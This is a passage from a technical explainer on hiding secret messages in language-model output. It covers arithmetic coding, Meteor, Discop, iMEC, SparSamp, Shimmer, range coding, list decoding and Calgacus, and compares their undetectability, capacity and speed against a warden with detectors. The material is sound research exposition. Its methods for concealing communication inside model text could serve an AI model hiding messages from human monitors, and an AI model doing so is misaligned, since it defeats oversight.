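2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "Sunny" gets 0 to 0.6, "cold" gets 0.6 to 0.9, and "wet" gets 0.9 to 1.
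3. Write the token whose interval contains the fraction, in this case "cold".
4. Stretch that interval to fill the range from 0 to 1. The fraction becomes (0.6875 − 0.6) / 0.3 ≈ 0.29.
5. Add "cold" to the text, ask the model for the next distribution and repeat.

The table continues the sentence with invented probabilities for the next two words. Its last two columns show what the receiver can infer after each word.

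| Intervals | Sender's fraction | Word | Original fraction lies between | Bits known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny 0–0.6, cold 0.6–0.9, wet 0.9–1 | 0.6875 | cold | 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 |
| and 0–0.5, but 0.5–1 | 0.29 | and | 0.6 and 0.75 | 10 |
| grey 0–0.55, windy 0.55–1 | 0.58 | windy | 0.6825 and 0.75 | 101 |

The receiver has the same model and prompt, so he can compute the same intervals. When he reads "cold", he knows that the fraction is at least 0.6 and below 0.9. Every fraction in that range starts with 1 in binary, so he has the first bit. "And" narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.75, where every fraction starts with the bits 10. After "windy" he knows three bits, and the sender continues until the text also determines the fourth. This works only if the receiver's software divides the text into the same tokens that the sender's model wrote, and sometimes it doesn't.

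Unlike a Huffman code, arithmetic coding can give a token a fractional number of bits. A random fraction falls between 0 and 0.6 in 60 percent of cases, so "sunny" appears exactly as often as the model would write it. A token with probability p narrows the range to p times its previous width, which encodes log₂(1/p) bits.

| Word | Model's probability | Probability with Huffman code | Bits with Huffman code | Probability with arithmetic coding | Bits with arithmetic coding |
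|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Average bits per word | | | 1.5 | | 1.30 |

On average, arithmetic coding hides as many bits per token as the entropy of the model's distribution, apart from small rounding errors. This is the most any scheme can hide without changing the model's probabilities.

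All this depends on the message looking random. In the usual 8-bit codes for English text, the first bit of every character is 0. If the sender skipped encryption, her fraction would always be below 0.5, so her first word would always be "sunny".

Encryption also protects the sender if the warden has the same model. If he guesses the prompt, he can run the receiver's procedure and get random-looking bits. But he would get the same kind of bits from any text the model wrote without a hidden message, so he can't tell from them whether there is a message.

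### The 2019 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues tested the method with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles and hid random bits in the next sentence it wrote. For comparison, they ran the block and Huffman codes on the same model.

Arithmetic coding had the lowest KL divergence at every capacity between 1 and 5 bits per word. When it used GPT-2's full, unmodified distribution, the divergence was 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ bits. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms.)

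The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each sentence was a likely continuation of the article. At rates up to 3 bits per word, the workers accepted more than half of the sentences from both arithmetic and Huffman coding. At 1 bit per word, their ratings of sentences from both methods didn't differ significantly from their ratings of the real next sentences. Huffman coding scored slightly higher than arithmetic coding, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

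Ziegler and colleagues had to lower the temperature to reach 1 bit per word. The temperature divides every score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.5, "sunny" would rise from 60 to 78 percent, and the entropy of the weather distribution would fall from 1.30 to 0.86 bits. The text becomes more conventional, but its probabilities no longer match those of the unmodified model. The divergence was lowest at a temperature of 1, with about 4 bits per word, but the sentences passed as human only at 0.4.

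That conflict arose largely because GPT-2's normal output contained obvious mistakes. In one test, it continued an article about a body painter by saying that "the volunteers are drugged and disoriented after their arrival". Current models write much better, so the human ratings are mainly of historical interest. The divergence figure remains more relevant because it doesn't depend on how good the model's normal output is.

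Ziegler and colleagues also hid messages written in English. They used GPT-2 and ordinary arithmetic coding to compress the message into bits, then hid the bits in a news story. The story came out about as long as the message. Compression makes the bits look nearly random but doesn't keep the message secret. A warden with GPT-2 and the right context could decompress it, so the sender should still encrypt the bits before hiding them.

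### What truncation and rounding cost

In most of their tests, Ziegler and colleagues used only the 300 most probable tokens at each step. This kept the program from choosing very unlikely words that would look odd to a reader. It also made coding faster, because the program worked with 300 tokens instead of GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000.

Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, calculated the divergence that this truncation adds. If the K remaining tokens have a total probability of Z, the divergence is −log₂ Z. For example, if the program drops "wet" from the weather distribution, the remaining words have a total probability of 0.9, so the divergence is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits.

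This formula measures D(P_S‖P_C), the reverse of Cachin's D(P_C‖P_S). Cachin's divergence would be infinite here, because the stegotext never contains a word that normal text sometimes does. A warden can look for that absence, since 50 innocent weather sentences have only about a 0.5 percent chance of never containing "wet". The absence is not evidence of a hidden message if the normal text also comes from a model with a truncated vocabulary, which is a common setting.

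A fixed K is too small for some tokens and needlessly large for others. Shen and colleagues instead set a limit, δ, on the divergence that truncation may add to each token. The program then keeps the fewest tokens whose total probability is at least 2^(−δ). With δ = 0.01, it keeps at least 99.3 percent of the probability. In one example, it kept 10 tokens after "Following the retreat" and 1,059 after "Following the retreat of the".

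The table shows some of their results for random messages, all with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. The divergence is in the same direction as in the truncation formula.

| Method | Hidden bits per token | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 8 bins | 3.00 | 2.66 |
| Huffman code, 128 tokens | 4.16 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic coding, 300 tokens | 3.47 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic coding, 900 tokens | 3.67 | 0.15 |
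| Self-adjusting arithmetic coding, δ = 0.01 | 4.78 | 0.10 |

The self-adjusting version had the highest capacity and the lowest divergence in this comparison. It was also slightly faster than ordinary arithmetic coding, taking 1.7 seconds per sentence instead of 2.1. Human judges accepted 51 percent of its sentences as likely continuations of a news article, compared with 67 percent of the real ones. They rejected the others mostly for factual errors.

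The measured divergence of 0.10 bits is about ten times the limit of 0.01. The limit covers only truncation, so rounding may account for some of the difference. A 1,000-bit message is a fraction with 1,000 binary places, far more than an ordinary computer number can hold, so the program works with a short stretch of the message at a time. Whenever the text determines the first bit of that stretch, the program removes it and adds the next bit of the message to the end.

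Shen and colleagues used 26 binary places, which divide the full range into about 67 million steps. Each token has to get a whole number of steps, so its probability changes slightly. The rounding can be coarser when the current range straddles 0.5, because the range then gets narrower without settling the first bit. Ziegler and colleagues' divergence was tiny, which suggests that rounding doesn't have to distort the probabilities much. Later methods preserve them exactly.

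Shen and colleagues also proposed tightening the limit with each token, from δ₀ for the first to δ₀/4 for the second, δ₀/9 for the third and so on. These limits add up to less than 1.65 δ₀ however long the text is. But the limit for the hundredth token is only δ₀/10,000, so the program would have to keep nearly the whole vocabulary.

### Words the model is nearly certain of

The number of hidden bits a token can carry varies widely. Under the smallest GPT-2 model, the word after "I like your" has an entropy of 11.2 bits, while the word after "It is on top" has only 0.43. If "of" has a probability of 0.98, choosing it encodes 0.03 bits.

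Arithmetic coding adjusts to this automatically, but Huffman coding doesn't, so Dai and Cai added a check called patient-Huffman. Before each token, the program measures how far the Huffman code would distort the distribution. If the distortion exceeds a threshold, the program draws the token normally and hides nothing in it. The receiver runs the same check to identify which tokens to skip. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.8 bits reduced the average divergence to 0.27 bits, but the text carried only 1.85 bits per token.

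Predictable text can hide fewer bits per token, and the sender can't hide more without distorting the text. A 128-bit encryption key fits into about 32 tokens at 4 bits per token. At 0.16 bits per token, the entropy in the weather example where "sunny" had a probability of 0.98, the same key would need about 800 tokens. Lists of known facts, legal formulas and computer code are therefore poor places to hide a message, while stories and casual conversation usually leave more choice.

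### Text that breaks off

The basic method stops as soon as the text determines the last bit of the message, even in the middle of a sentence. Two of the texts that Ziegler and colleagues printed end with "and he also" and "even that is disputed by k". A warden can find this suspicious without statistics, particularly if every letter from the same sender breaks off.

KL divergence per token doesn't reflect abrupt endings, because it measures only how the program chooses tokens, not how it stops. The human ratings don't reflect them either, since Ziegler and colleagues showed the workers complete sentences. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still list abrupt endings and limited capacity among the field's open challenges.

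The sender can add random bits after the message and let the model continue until the text ends naturally. To show the receiver where the message ends, the sender can put its length at the start or a special marker at the end, inside the encrypted part. Ziegler and colleagues assume such a marker. The extra text matters little in a long letter, but under a strict length limit, as in a short social media post, the sender may run out of room before the model reaches a good place to stop.

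## Keeping the model's probabilities unchanged: Meteor, Discop and successors

Arithmetic coding keeps the output close to what the model would normally write, but rounding shifts the probabilities slightly. Since 2021, researchers have tried to remove this shift completely. If the software writes every token with exactly the probability it would have in ordinary sampling, the KL divergence is zero, and no test on the text alone can do better than guessing. Wang and Moulin call this condition "perfect undetectability" in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*.

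Ordinary sampling draws a random number to choose each token. Most of the newer methods instead use the message combined with random numbers that Alice and Bob share. As long as the result is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, the token probabilities stay the same for every message. The methods differ mainly in how many bits Bob can recover from each token.

### What the proofs assume

Alice and Bob need a key that the warden can't guess. If the key were an endless supply of truly random numbers, the divergence would be zero even against a warden with unlimited computing power. In practice they share a short key, and a pseudorandom generator expands it into as many numbers as they need. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every short key, so the guarantee is only the weaker, computational kind that Hopper and colleagues defined. This is one reason papers call similar schemes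 "perfectly secure" in one place and "computationally secure" in another.

Pang and Bai (2026) give a typical proof in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*. They first replace the pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones. A warden who noticed the switch could tell pseudorandom numbers from random ones, which a good generator prevents. They then show that, with truly random numbers, each token appears with exactly the probability the model gives it, whatever the message. Therefore, no warden with realistic computing power can distinguish stegotext from ordinary sampled text.

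Most of the schemes also require both sides to compute exactly the same next-token distribution, and the receiver to divide the text into the same tokens as the sender. The normal traffic must also be output from the same model with the same prompt and settings. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, follow Cachin in assuming that the sender, receiver and warden all know the exact distribution of normal text.

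The proofs cover only the text. Pang and Bai note that their scheme doesn't hide who is writing to whom or how often. Oxford Sparks warns in *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* that somebody could find a steganography app on the user's phone.

### Meteor masks the message again for every token

Gabriel Kaptchuk and three colleagues presented Meteor in 2021. In the weather sentence, where "sunny" has the interval from 0 to 0.6, "cold" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "wet" from 0.9 to 1, it works as follows:

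1. The key produces a string of pseudorandom bits, called the mask. The program flips each message bit that lines up with a 1 in the mask, so the message 0110 and the mask 1101 give 1011.
2. The program reads the result as the binary fraction 0.6875 and writes the word whose interval contains it, "cold".
3. Bob reads "cold" and learns, as with arithmetic coding, that the first masked bit is 1. The mask also starts with 1, so he flips the bit back to 0.
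4. Alice's program moves on to the second message bit and masks the rest of the message with new pseudorandom bits before it chooses the next word.

The number of bits a word carries is the number of leading bits that all the fractions in its interval share.

| Word | Probability | Interval in binary | Shared leading bits | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.0000… to 0.1001… | none | 0 |
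| cold | 0.3 | 0.1001… to 0.1110… | 1 | 1 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.1110… to 0.1111… | 111 | 3 |

The average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 bits, less than half of the 1.30 bits of entropy. Choosing "sunny" narrows the fraction by 0.74 bits, but Meteor discards that information when it starts again with the next word.

The new mask is necessary because "sunny" uses up no message bits, so the same bits also choose the next word. Suppose the next word is "and" for fractions below 0.5 and "but" for the rest. With the old mask, the fraction would again be below 0.6, so "but" would follow "sunny" one time in six instead of half the time. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by stretching the chosen interval, which leaves the fraction evenly distributed if the message is perfectly random and the arithmetic is exact. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography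 via Range Coding*, still count the reuse of randomness as a security flaw in any method that relies only on the message's own bits.

The order of the intervals also affects capacity. If "wet" came between "sunny" and "cold", its interval would run from 0.6 to 0.7, and the numbers in it would share only their first two bits, reducing the average to 0.5 bits. A version of Meteor therefore reorders the tokens before each choice, which hides more bits but takes longer.

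Researchers disagree about whether Meteor keeps the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Shifting-Merging*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2025) list it among the three most advanced methods with formal security proofs. Yan and Murawaki say it distorts the distribution, and Yan and colleagues mark it as doing so in their survey. With exact arithmetic, the masked fraction is evenly distributed and the divergence is zero, but real software rounds the intervals to a fixed number of binary places. With three places, "sunny", "cold" and "wet" would get probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, a divergence of 0.011 bits.

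Yan and Murawaki measured a divergence of 0.042 bits per token for Meteor with GPT-2. After 100 tokens the divergence would be 4.2 bits, and Cachin's lower bound on the chance that a detector misses the message would drop to about 5 percent. However, Pang and Bai (2025) say in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* that Meteor often works with 32 or 64 bits at a time. Rounding at that precision should cause a much smaller divergence, so Yan and Murawaki's figure may reflect the particular software they tested.

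### Discop shifts one random number

Jinyang Ding and colleagues published Discop, short for "distribution copies", in 2023. Alice and Bob use their key to produce the same random number, r, for each token. The program samples the token with r to hide a 0 and with r + 0.5 to hide a 1, subtracting 1 if the sum reaches 1.

If r is 0.3, a message bit of 0 leaves it at 0.3, which gives "sunny", and a bit of 1 changes it to 0.8, which gives "cold". Bob knows r, so he can compute both words and tell which bit Alice sent. If r is 0.05, the two numbers are 0.05 and 0.55, which both give "sunny", so Alice writes "sunny" and saves her bit for the next word. Bob can see that both bits give the same word, so he knows to skip it. This happens when r is between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.5 and 0.6. The words differ in the other 80 percent of cases, so the sentence carries 0.8 bits on average.

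Both r and the shifted number are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each word keeps its normal probability.

Alice can't hide two bits at once by choosing between r and three further numbers, spaced a quarter apart, because "sunny" fills more than half of the range. At least two of the four numbers always land on it, so Bob can never recover both bits. If "sunny" had a probability of 0.98, even the one-bit version would carry only 0.04 bits on average.

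A second version of Discop avoids this by using the Huffman tree from RNN-Stega. The first branch separates "sunny" (0.6) from the group of "cold" and "wet" (0.4), and the second separates "cold" (0.75 of the group) from "wet" (0.25). Discop applies the half-shift at each branch with a new random number. The first branch carries 0.8 bits. The program reaches the second branch 40 percent of the time, and the two readings differ there half the time, which adds 0.2 bits. The total is 1.0 bit, or 77 percent of the entropy.

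Unlike RNN-Stega, Discop keeps each branch's true probability and hides less data when the two branches' probabilities are unequal. Its disadvantage is that it has to build a new tree for every token, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

### iMEC and the mathematics of couplings

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues looked for a description that would fit every perfectly secure scheme. They found it in couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities whose row totals give one distribution and whose column totals give the other. This coupling links one encrypted bit to the weather sentence:

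| Encrypted bit | sunny | cold | wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The sender reads across the row for her bit. For 0, she always writes "sunny". For 1, she writes "sunny" 20 percent of the time, "cold" 60 percent and "wet" 20 percent. The receiver reads down the column for the word he receives. If the word is "cold" or "wet", the bit is 1. If it is "sunny", the bit is 0 with probability 5/6.

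Any encoding method produces such a table. Each entry is the probability of an encrypted message multiplied by the probability that the method writes a particular text for it. The rows add up to the probabilities of the messages, as a coupling requires, and the columns add up to the probabilities of the stegotexts. The table is a coupling, and the method perfectly secure, if and only if the column totals equal the probabilities of normal text. Cachin's one-bit scheme is not perfectly secure because its column totals, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, differ from those probabilities.

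Many couplings are useless. If both rows contained 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the warden would learn nothing, but neither would the receiver. The information that the receiver gets is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where X is the encrypted message, S is the stegotext and H(X, S) is the entropy of the whole table. Perfect security fixes H(S), and H(X) is fixed too, so the best table is the one with the lowest joint entropy. For one bit and the weather sentence, that is the table above. Its joint entropy is 1.69 bits, and the receiver gets 1 + 1.30 − 1.69 ≈ 0.61 bits.

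Finding this minimum entropy coupling is computationally hard for large tables, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest possible joint entropy. The researchers' method, iMEC, splits the encrypted message into blocks, which were 10, 16 or 20 bits long in their tests. For each token, it picks the block the receiver is least certain about and couples that block's possible values with the next-token distribution. It draws the token from the table row for the block's true value, and the sender and receiver then update the probability of each value. When the text ends, the receiver chooses the most probable value for every block.

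That last step is a guess and can be wrong. In Pang and Bai's 2025 tests, the receiver got 99.5 percent of the bits right with Qwen2, 88 percent with Mistral and 84 percent with Llama 3. The method took 3.8 seconds per token with Mistral, compared with 0.03 seconds for ordinary sampling.

### SparSamp and Shimmer keep leftover information

Meteor and Discop decode each token separately, so they lose any information that doesn't amount to a whole bit. Two methods from 2025 carry this information forward to later tokens.

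SparSamp, by Yaofei Wang and colleagues, takes a block of the message and gives each possible value of the block its own random number. For a two-bit block, the four numbers are a quarter apart. Suppose that the shared random number is 0.05 and Alice wants to send 01:

- The values 00, 01, 10 and 11 get the numbers 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. The first three give "sunny" and the last gives "cold". Alice writes "sunny", which rules out 11.
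- For the next word, the program spaces the three remaining values a third apart, starting from a new random number, 0.1. Now 00 and 01 give "and" while 10 gives "but". Alice writes "and", which rules out 10.
- The last two values are half apart. With a random number of 0.2, 00 gives "grey" and 01 gives "windy". Alice writes "windy", and Bob knows that the block is 01.

Some capacity is still wasted at the end of each block. When only two possible values remain for the block, the next word can convey at most one bit, even if many words are plausible at that point. Using longer blocks makes this happen less often.

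Shimmer (spelled "ShiMer" in the preprint), by Bai and colleagues, is closer to arithmetic coding. The program adds a shared random number to the message fraction, writes the word whose interval contains the sum, and shifts that interval back by the same amount. If the message fraction is 0.6875 and the random number is 0.2, the sum is 0.8875, which falls in the interval for "cold". Bob moves that interval back by 0.2 and learns that the message fraction is between 0.4 and 0.7. He can't read the first bit yet, since some fractions in that range start with 0 and others with 1. But the next word will narrow the range, so none of the 1.74 bits that "cold" carries are lost.

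The method has trouble when an interval wraps around. If the random number is 0.5, the sum is 1.1875, which wraps around to 0.1875 and gives "sunny". Moving the interval back by 0.5 splits it into two pieces, 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.1. Keeping both pieces could double the number of ranges each time, so Shimmer writes "sunny", but the word conveys nothing about the message. Without further measures, the weather sentence would carry 0.84 bits on average.

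A word's interval splits when it contains the shared random number, so Shimmer reorders the words to put a short interval around that number. For a random number of 0.35, the order "cold", "wet", "sunny" puts the number inside the interval for "wet", so only that rare word would cause a split. Bob knows the random number and can repeat the reordering. In Bai and colleagues' tests with Llama 2, splitting wasted about 15 percent of the information without reordering and less than 3 percent with it.

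### Range coding treats the message as one number

Yan and Murawaki use range coding, a 1979 relative of arithmetic coding, and treat the entire message as a whole number. The message 1011, for example, is 11 in the range from 0 to 16. "Sunny" gets 0 to 9.6, "cold" 9.6 to 14.4 and "wet" 14.4 to 16.

In this simple version, "sunny" appears 62.5 percent of the time instead of the model's 60, because ten of the 16 possible messages, 0 to 9, fall in its interval. A longer message reduces the error at the start, but the range always shrinks to a few whole numbers by the end.

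Their solution is to move the number by a shared random amount before each word, a step they call rotation. If the number passes the top of the current range, it continues from the bottom. The number can then fall anywhere in the range, not just on whole numbers, and each word gets exactly its normal probability. In this example, the shared random number is 0.1 both times:

1. The range is 16 wide, so the program adds 1.6 to 11. The result, 12.6, gives "cold", and the new range is 9.6 to 14.4.
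2. This range is 4.8 wide, so the program adds 0.48. The result, 13.08, falls in the upper half, which gives "but". The new range is 12 to 14.4.
3. The middle of this range, 13.2, is within 0.5 of 13.08, so the program stops.
4. Bob starts from 13.2 and subtracts 0.48 and then 1.6. He gets 11.12, rounds it to 11 and reads 1011.

The two words carry only 1.74 + 1 = 2.74 bits, yet Bob recovered four. He got the rest from the text stopping there, from which he could infer that the middle of the range was close enough. Yan and Murawaki attribute measurements of entropy use slightly above 100 percent to chance, but this early stop may also contribute.

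The stopping point is also the weakest part of Yan and Murawaki's security argument. Their proof of zero divergence covers the choice of each token. For the length of the text, they argue only informally that a warden can't compute when the program would stop. A warden with the same model could add up the information in each token and notice that the texts keep ending near 128 bits. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers scored between 48 and 53 percent against range coding, but this test couldn't detect the problem because each stegotext was paired with a normal text of the same length. Alice could avoid the problem by continuing the same procedure until the text ends naturally, but she would lose some capacity. She and Bob also have to agree on the length of the message beforehand.

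### List decoding keeps up to a million candidates

In Pang and Bai's 2026 scheme, Alice and Bob each keep a list of candidate messages that includes the true one, and they never try to decode a single token. For each candidate, the program uses shared random numbers to draw a separate word from the model's distribution. Suppose the message starts with 10 and the draws are "sunny" for 00, "cold" for 01, "sunny" for 10 and "wet" for 11. Alice writes "sunny", and both sides delete 01 and 11. They then extend each remaining candidate by one bit, which gives 000, 001, 100 and 101, and draw again.

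Because the draws are independent, the word drawn for the true candidate is an ordinary sample from the model. If that word has probability p, about a fraction p of the candidates remain, which removes about log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty. With a large list, hardly any of this information is lost. In the main experiment, the list held up to 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, and the program drew one word per candidate for each token. The alias method, a fast sampling technique from the 1970s, made the extra time negligible.

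Many candidates remain when the message ends, so Alice adds a 20-bit suffix that Bob can compute from the key, and he keeps the candidate that ends with it. Pang and Bai put the chance of error at less than one in a million and found no errors in 1,000 texts per model. But their bound applies to a single wrong candidate. Among a million wrong candidates, about one should match a 20-bit suffix by chance, so a 40-bit suffix would be safer.

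### A scheme that needs only a random seed

Many companies let customers use a model without showing them its probabilities, which rules out most of these methods. Pang and Bai's 2025 scheme needs only an interface that accepts a random seed and returns a token. It uses the same kind of candidate list, but gets each candidate's token by sending the interface a different seed derived from the key. Bob sends the same seeds and gets the same tokens. When the model ends its text, he keeps the opening bits that all remaining candidates share, so the text never has to break off.

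Using Meteor through such an interface would take at least 2³² samples per token. The new scheme can work with 16 or fewer, and it still used more than 90 percent of the entropy with Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3. It took about as long as ordinary sampling, but the researchers ran the models on their own machines. With a remote interface and a limit of 16 candidates, a 200-token text would take 1,600 to 3,200 requests, and the provider would see all of them. The interface would also have to return the same token for the same seed every time.

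### Capacity and speed compared

Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts for each method and model. They prompted the model with the first ten words of a web text and drew tokens from its full vocabulary at a temperature of 1.

| Method | KL divergence, GPT-2 (bits per token) | Bits per token, GPT-2 | Entropy used, GPT-2 | Bits per second, GPT-2 | Bits per token, Llama 2 | Entropy used, Llama 2 | Bits per second, Llama 2 |
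|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5.86 | 100% | 1,025 | 3.53 | 100% | 104 |
| Meteor | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72% | 950 | 2.42 | 69% | 99 |
| Meteor, reordered | 0.041 | 4.77 | 82% | 25 | 2.89 | 82% | 50 |
| iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71% | 27 | 2.48 | 72% | 10 |
| Discop | 0 | 2.31 | 39% | 218 | 1.50 | 43% | 128 |
| Discop, Huffman tree | 0 | 5.58 | 95% | 44 | 3.33 | 96% | 26 |
| SparSamp | 0 | 5.74 | 97% | 1,268 | 3.38 | 98% | 326 |
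| Range coding with rotation | 0 | 5.93 | 100% | 1,555 | 3.57 | 101% | 146 |

The zero divergences follow from the proofs. Shimmer, list decoding and the seeded-interface scheme also have zero divergence in theory if the random numbers are truly random. In practice, software has to round numbers, which can give a warden a weakness to exploit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured iMEC's divergence and found it no larger than the computer's numerical precision.

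They also reported that iMEC generally hid more data per token than arithmetic coding or Meteor. But in Yan and Murawaki's tests, iMEC hid about 30 percent less than arithmetic coding and about as much as Meteor without reordering. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, since the earlier GPT-2 tests used only the most probable tokens.

Researchers also disagree about SparSamp's theoretical speed. Yan and Murawaki accept its developers' claim that the extra work per token is constant. The survey by Yan and colleagues, which Murawaki co-wrote, instead lists a complexity that doubles with every bit added to the block, and Pang and Bai (2025) also suspect that the complexity depends on block size. In practice, SparSamp was the fastest method with Llama 2.

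Pang and Bai's 2026 paper compares several methods on newer models that answer users' questions. Entropy use here means the number of hidden bits divided by the information in the text actually produced. The models again used their full vocabulary at a temperature of 1 and produced texts of up to 800 tokens.

| Method | Mistral: bits per token (entropy used) | Qwen2: bits per token (entropy used) | Llama 3: bits per token (entropy used) | Seconds per token, Llama 3 |
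|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.60 (63%) | 0.96 (59%) | 0.36 (54%) | 0.059 |
| Discop, Huffman tree | 0.74 (80%) | 1.23 (85%) | 0.51 (77%) | 0.109 |
| SparSamp | 0.81 (87%) | 1.36 (91%) | 0.63 (93%) | 0.058 |
| Shimmer | 0.64 (78%) | 1.15 (84%) | 0.57 (72%) | 0.058 |
| List decoding | 0.79 (98%) | 1.60 (99%) | 0.67 (99%) | 0.052 |

Ordinary sampling took 0.058 seconds per token with Llama 3, so most of the methods add practically no delay.

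Shimmer does worse in this later comparison than in the preprint by Bai and colleagues, where it used 87 to 98 percent of the entropy. Some of the models they tested were different, and they kept only the 100 most probable tokens. Without reordering, Shimmer used 70 to 84 percent in the preprint, close to the later results, so the later comparison may have left reordering out.

The newer models offer much less choice per token, and methods that decode each token separately lose the most capacity. Pang and Bai compare the minimum capacity that each method guarantees for an entropy of H bits per token. When H is 0.7, Meteor's formula, H/2 − 1/2, is negative and so guarantees nothing. Shimmer's formula, 2H/3 − 1/5, guarantees 0.27 bits, and list decoding guarantees almost the full 0.7. But even a method that uses all the entropy needs longer texts with these models. A 128-bit encryption key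 fits into about 22 tokens of GPT-2's web text with range coding, but takes about 190 tokens of Llama 3's answers with list decoding.

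## One text inside another of the same length: Calgacus

Calgacus turns one readable text into another on a different subject, whereas range coding and related methods hide a string of bits. Antonio Norelli and Michael Bronstein introduced the method in October 2025 in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

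### Copying the ranks

For each token in the secret text, Calgacus ranks the model's possible next tokens from most probable (rank 1) to least probable and records the actual token's rank. It then gives the model a secret prompt, which sets the subject of the new text and serves as the key, and at each step writes the token with the recorded rank.

Suppose the secret is "We attack at dawn" and the prompt is "A simple recipe for tomato soup:". The table lists invented predictions by rank, counting each word as one token. The predictions in each row depend on the words chosen in the rows above.

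| Predictions for the secret text | Rank of the secret word | Predictions after the prompt | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, I, We | 3 | Heat, Chop, Fry | Fry |
| are, have, will, attack | 4 | the, some, two, one | one |
| the, at | 2 | chopped, large | large |
| dawn | 1 | onion | onion |

The sender posts "Fry one large onion". The receiver gives his copy of the model the same prompt, looks up the rank of each word and gets 3, 4, 2 and 1. He then restarts the model without the prompt. Its third choice for the first word is "We", its fourth choice after "We" is "attack", and the remaining ranks give "at" and "dawn".

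In an example from the paper, the secret is an attack on Julius Caesar that begins "The current government has repeatedly failed". The ranks of these six tokens are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. After a prompt about British roast boar, the same ranks give "How lovely served with sweet roasted", and the text continues as a recipe.

### Why equal length is not free capacity

Each token of the secret gives one rank, and each rank gives one token of the stegotext, so the two texts always have the same number of tokens. Their word counts can differ. Chess notation takes more tokens per line than English, so a stegotext that hides a chess game looks longer than the game.

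Norelli and Bronstein call this "full capacity". If the secret could be any sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token would carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, more than four times what range coding achieved with Llama 2. But the method needs a secret that the model can largely predict. The paper prints the ranks for a 125-token passage about a footballer, in which 43 tokens have rank 1, 21 have rank 2, and 85 in total are in the top ten.

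A 24-word attack order for a board game has 131 characters, or 1,048 bits in the usual 8-bit code. The paper gives the order's log-probability as −107, which equals about 154 bits if the logarithm is natural. A compression program that used the model's predictions could store the order in roughly that space. The order has nearly 30 tokens, and its stegotext has the same number, so the stegotext carries between 5 and 6 bits per token.

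An unpredictable secret produces high ranks and therefore strange text. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of 32 random-looking letters and digits in a recipe, the result included "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages years long lost into places". For the same reason, the sender can't encrypt the secret first, as she would with arithmetic coding. In *CARTS*, the first formal analysis of the method, Ghantous and Mantzaris (2026) prove that the sender could scramble the ranks in any reversible way and the receiver could still decode them, but they warn that scrambling would turn many low ranks into high ones and ruin the prose.

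### Compressing first

The sender could instead compress the secret with a language model, encrypt the resulting bits and hide them with range coding. At the 3.57 bits per token that Yan and Murawaki measured with Llama 2, the 154-bit attack order would need about 43 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the secret. At list decoding's 0.67 bits per token with Llama 3, the order would need about 230 tokens. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already hidden compressed messages in text about as long as the original messages. Calgacus makes the two lengths exactly equal and is simpler, but it doesn't preserve the model's probabilities.

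Norelli and Bronstein explain why with a sentence about Britain that ends "invaded twice by Gaius Julius". Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 percent as the next word. Calgacus writes "Caesar" only if the next recorded rank is 1. In a 1,300-token article from the Economist, only about 40 percent of the tokens had that rank, so Calgacus would write some other word about 60 percent of the time. With probabilities of 95 and 40 percent, the KL divergence is at least 1 bit for this word. When no token has a high probability, Calgacus picks the top token too often.

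If the two texts come from very different models, such as a model of English and a model of whale sounds, their ranks may not correspond well. Norelli and Bronstein suggest converting the ranks with arithmetic coding in that case, which makes the method similar to compressing the message before hiding it.

### How plausible the texts are

For the main test, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, cut each to 85 tokens and computed its log-probability with Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They chose three as secrets: one of average probability, one two standard deviations above the average and one two below. They hid each secret in 100 texts, using different prompts. The log-probabilities of all 300 texts fell within the range of the real posts, while those of random words and random characters fell outside it.

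This is a lenient test. Reddit posts vary so much that the range is wide, and an unlikely word in one place can cancel out an overly obvious one elsewhere in the total. A warden with a model could check each token separately. *STEALTH* (2026), which tests a different hiding scheme, measures each token's log-probability and rank and the entropy of the distribution. It also computes numbers between 0 and 1 that are evenly spread if software sampled the text normally. A text that keeps avoiding near-certain words like "Caesar" should stand out on such measures.

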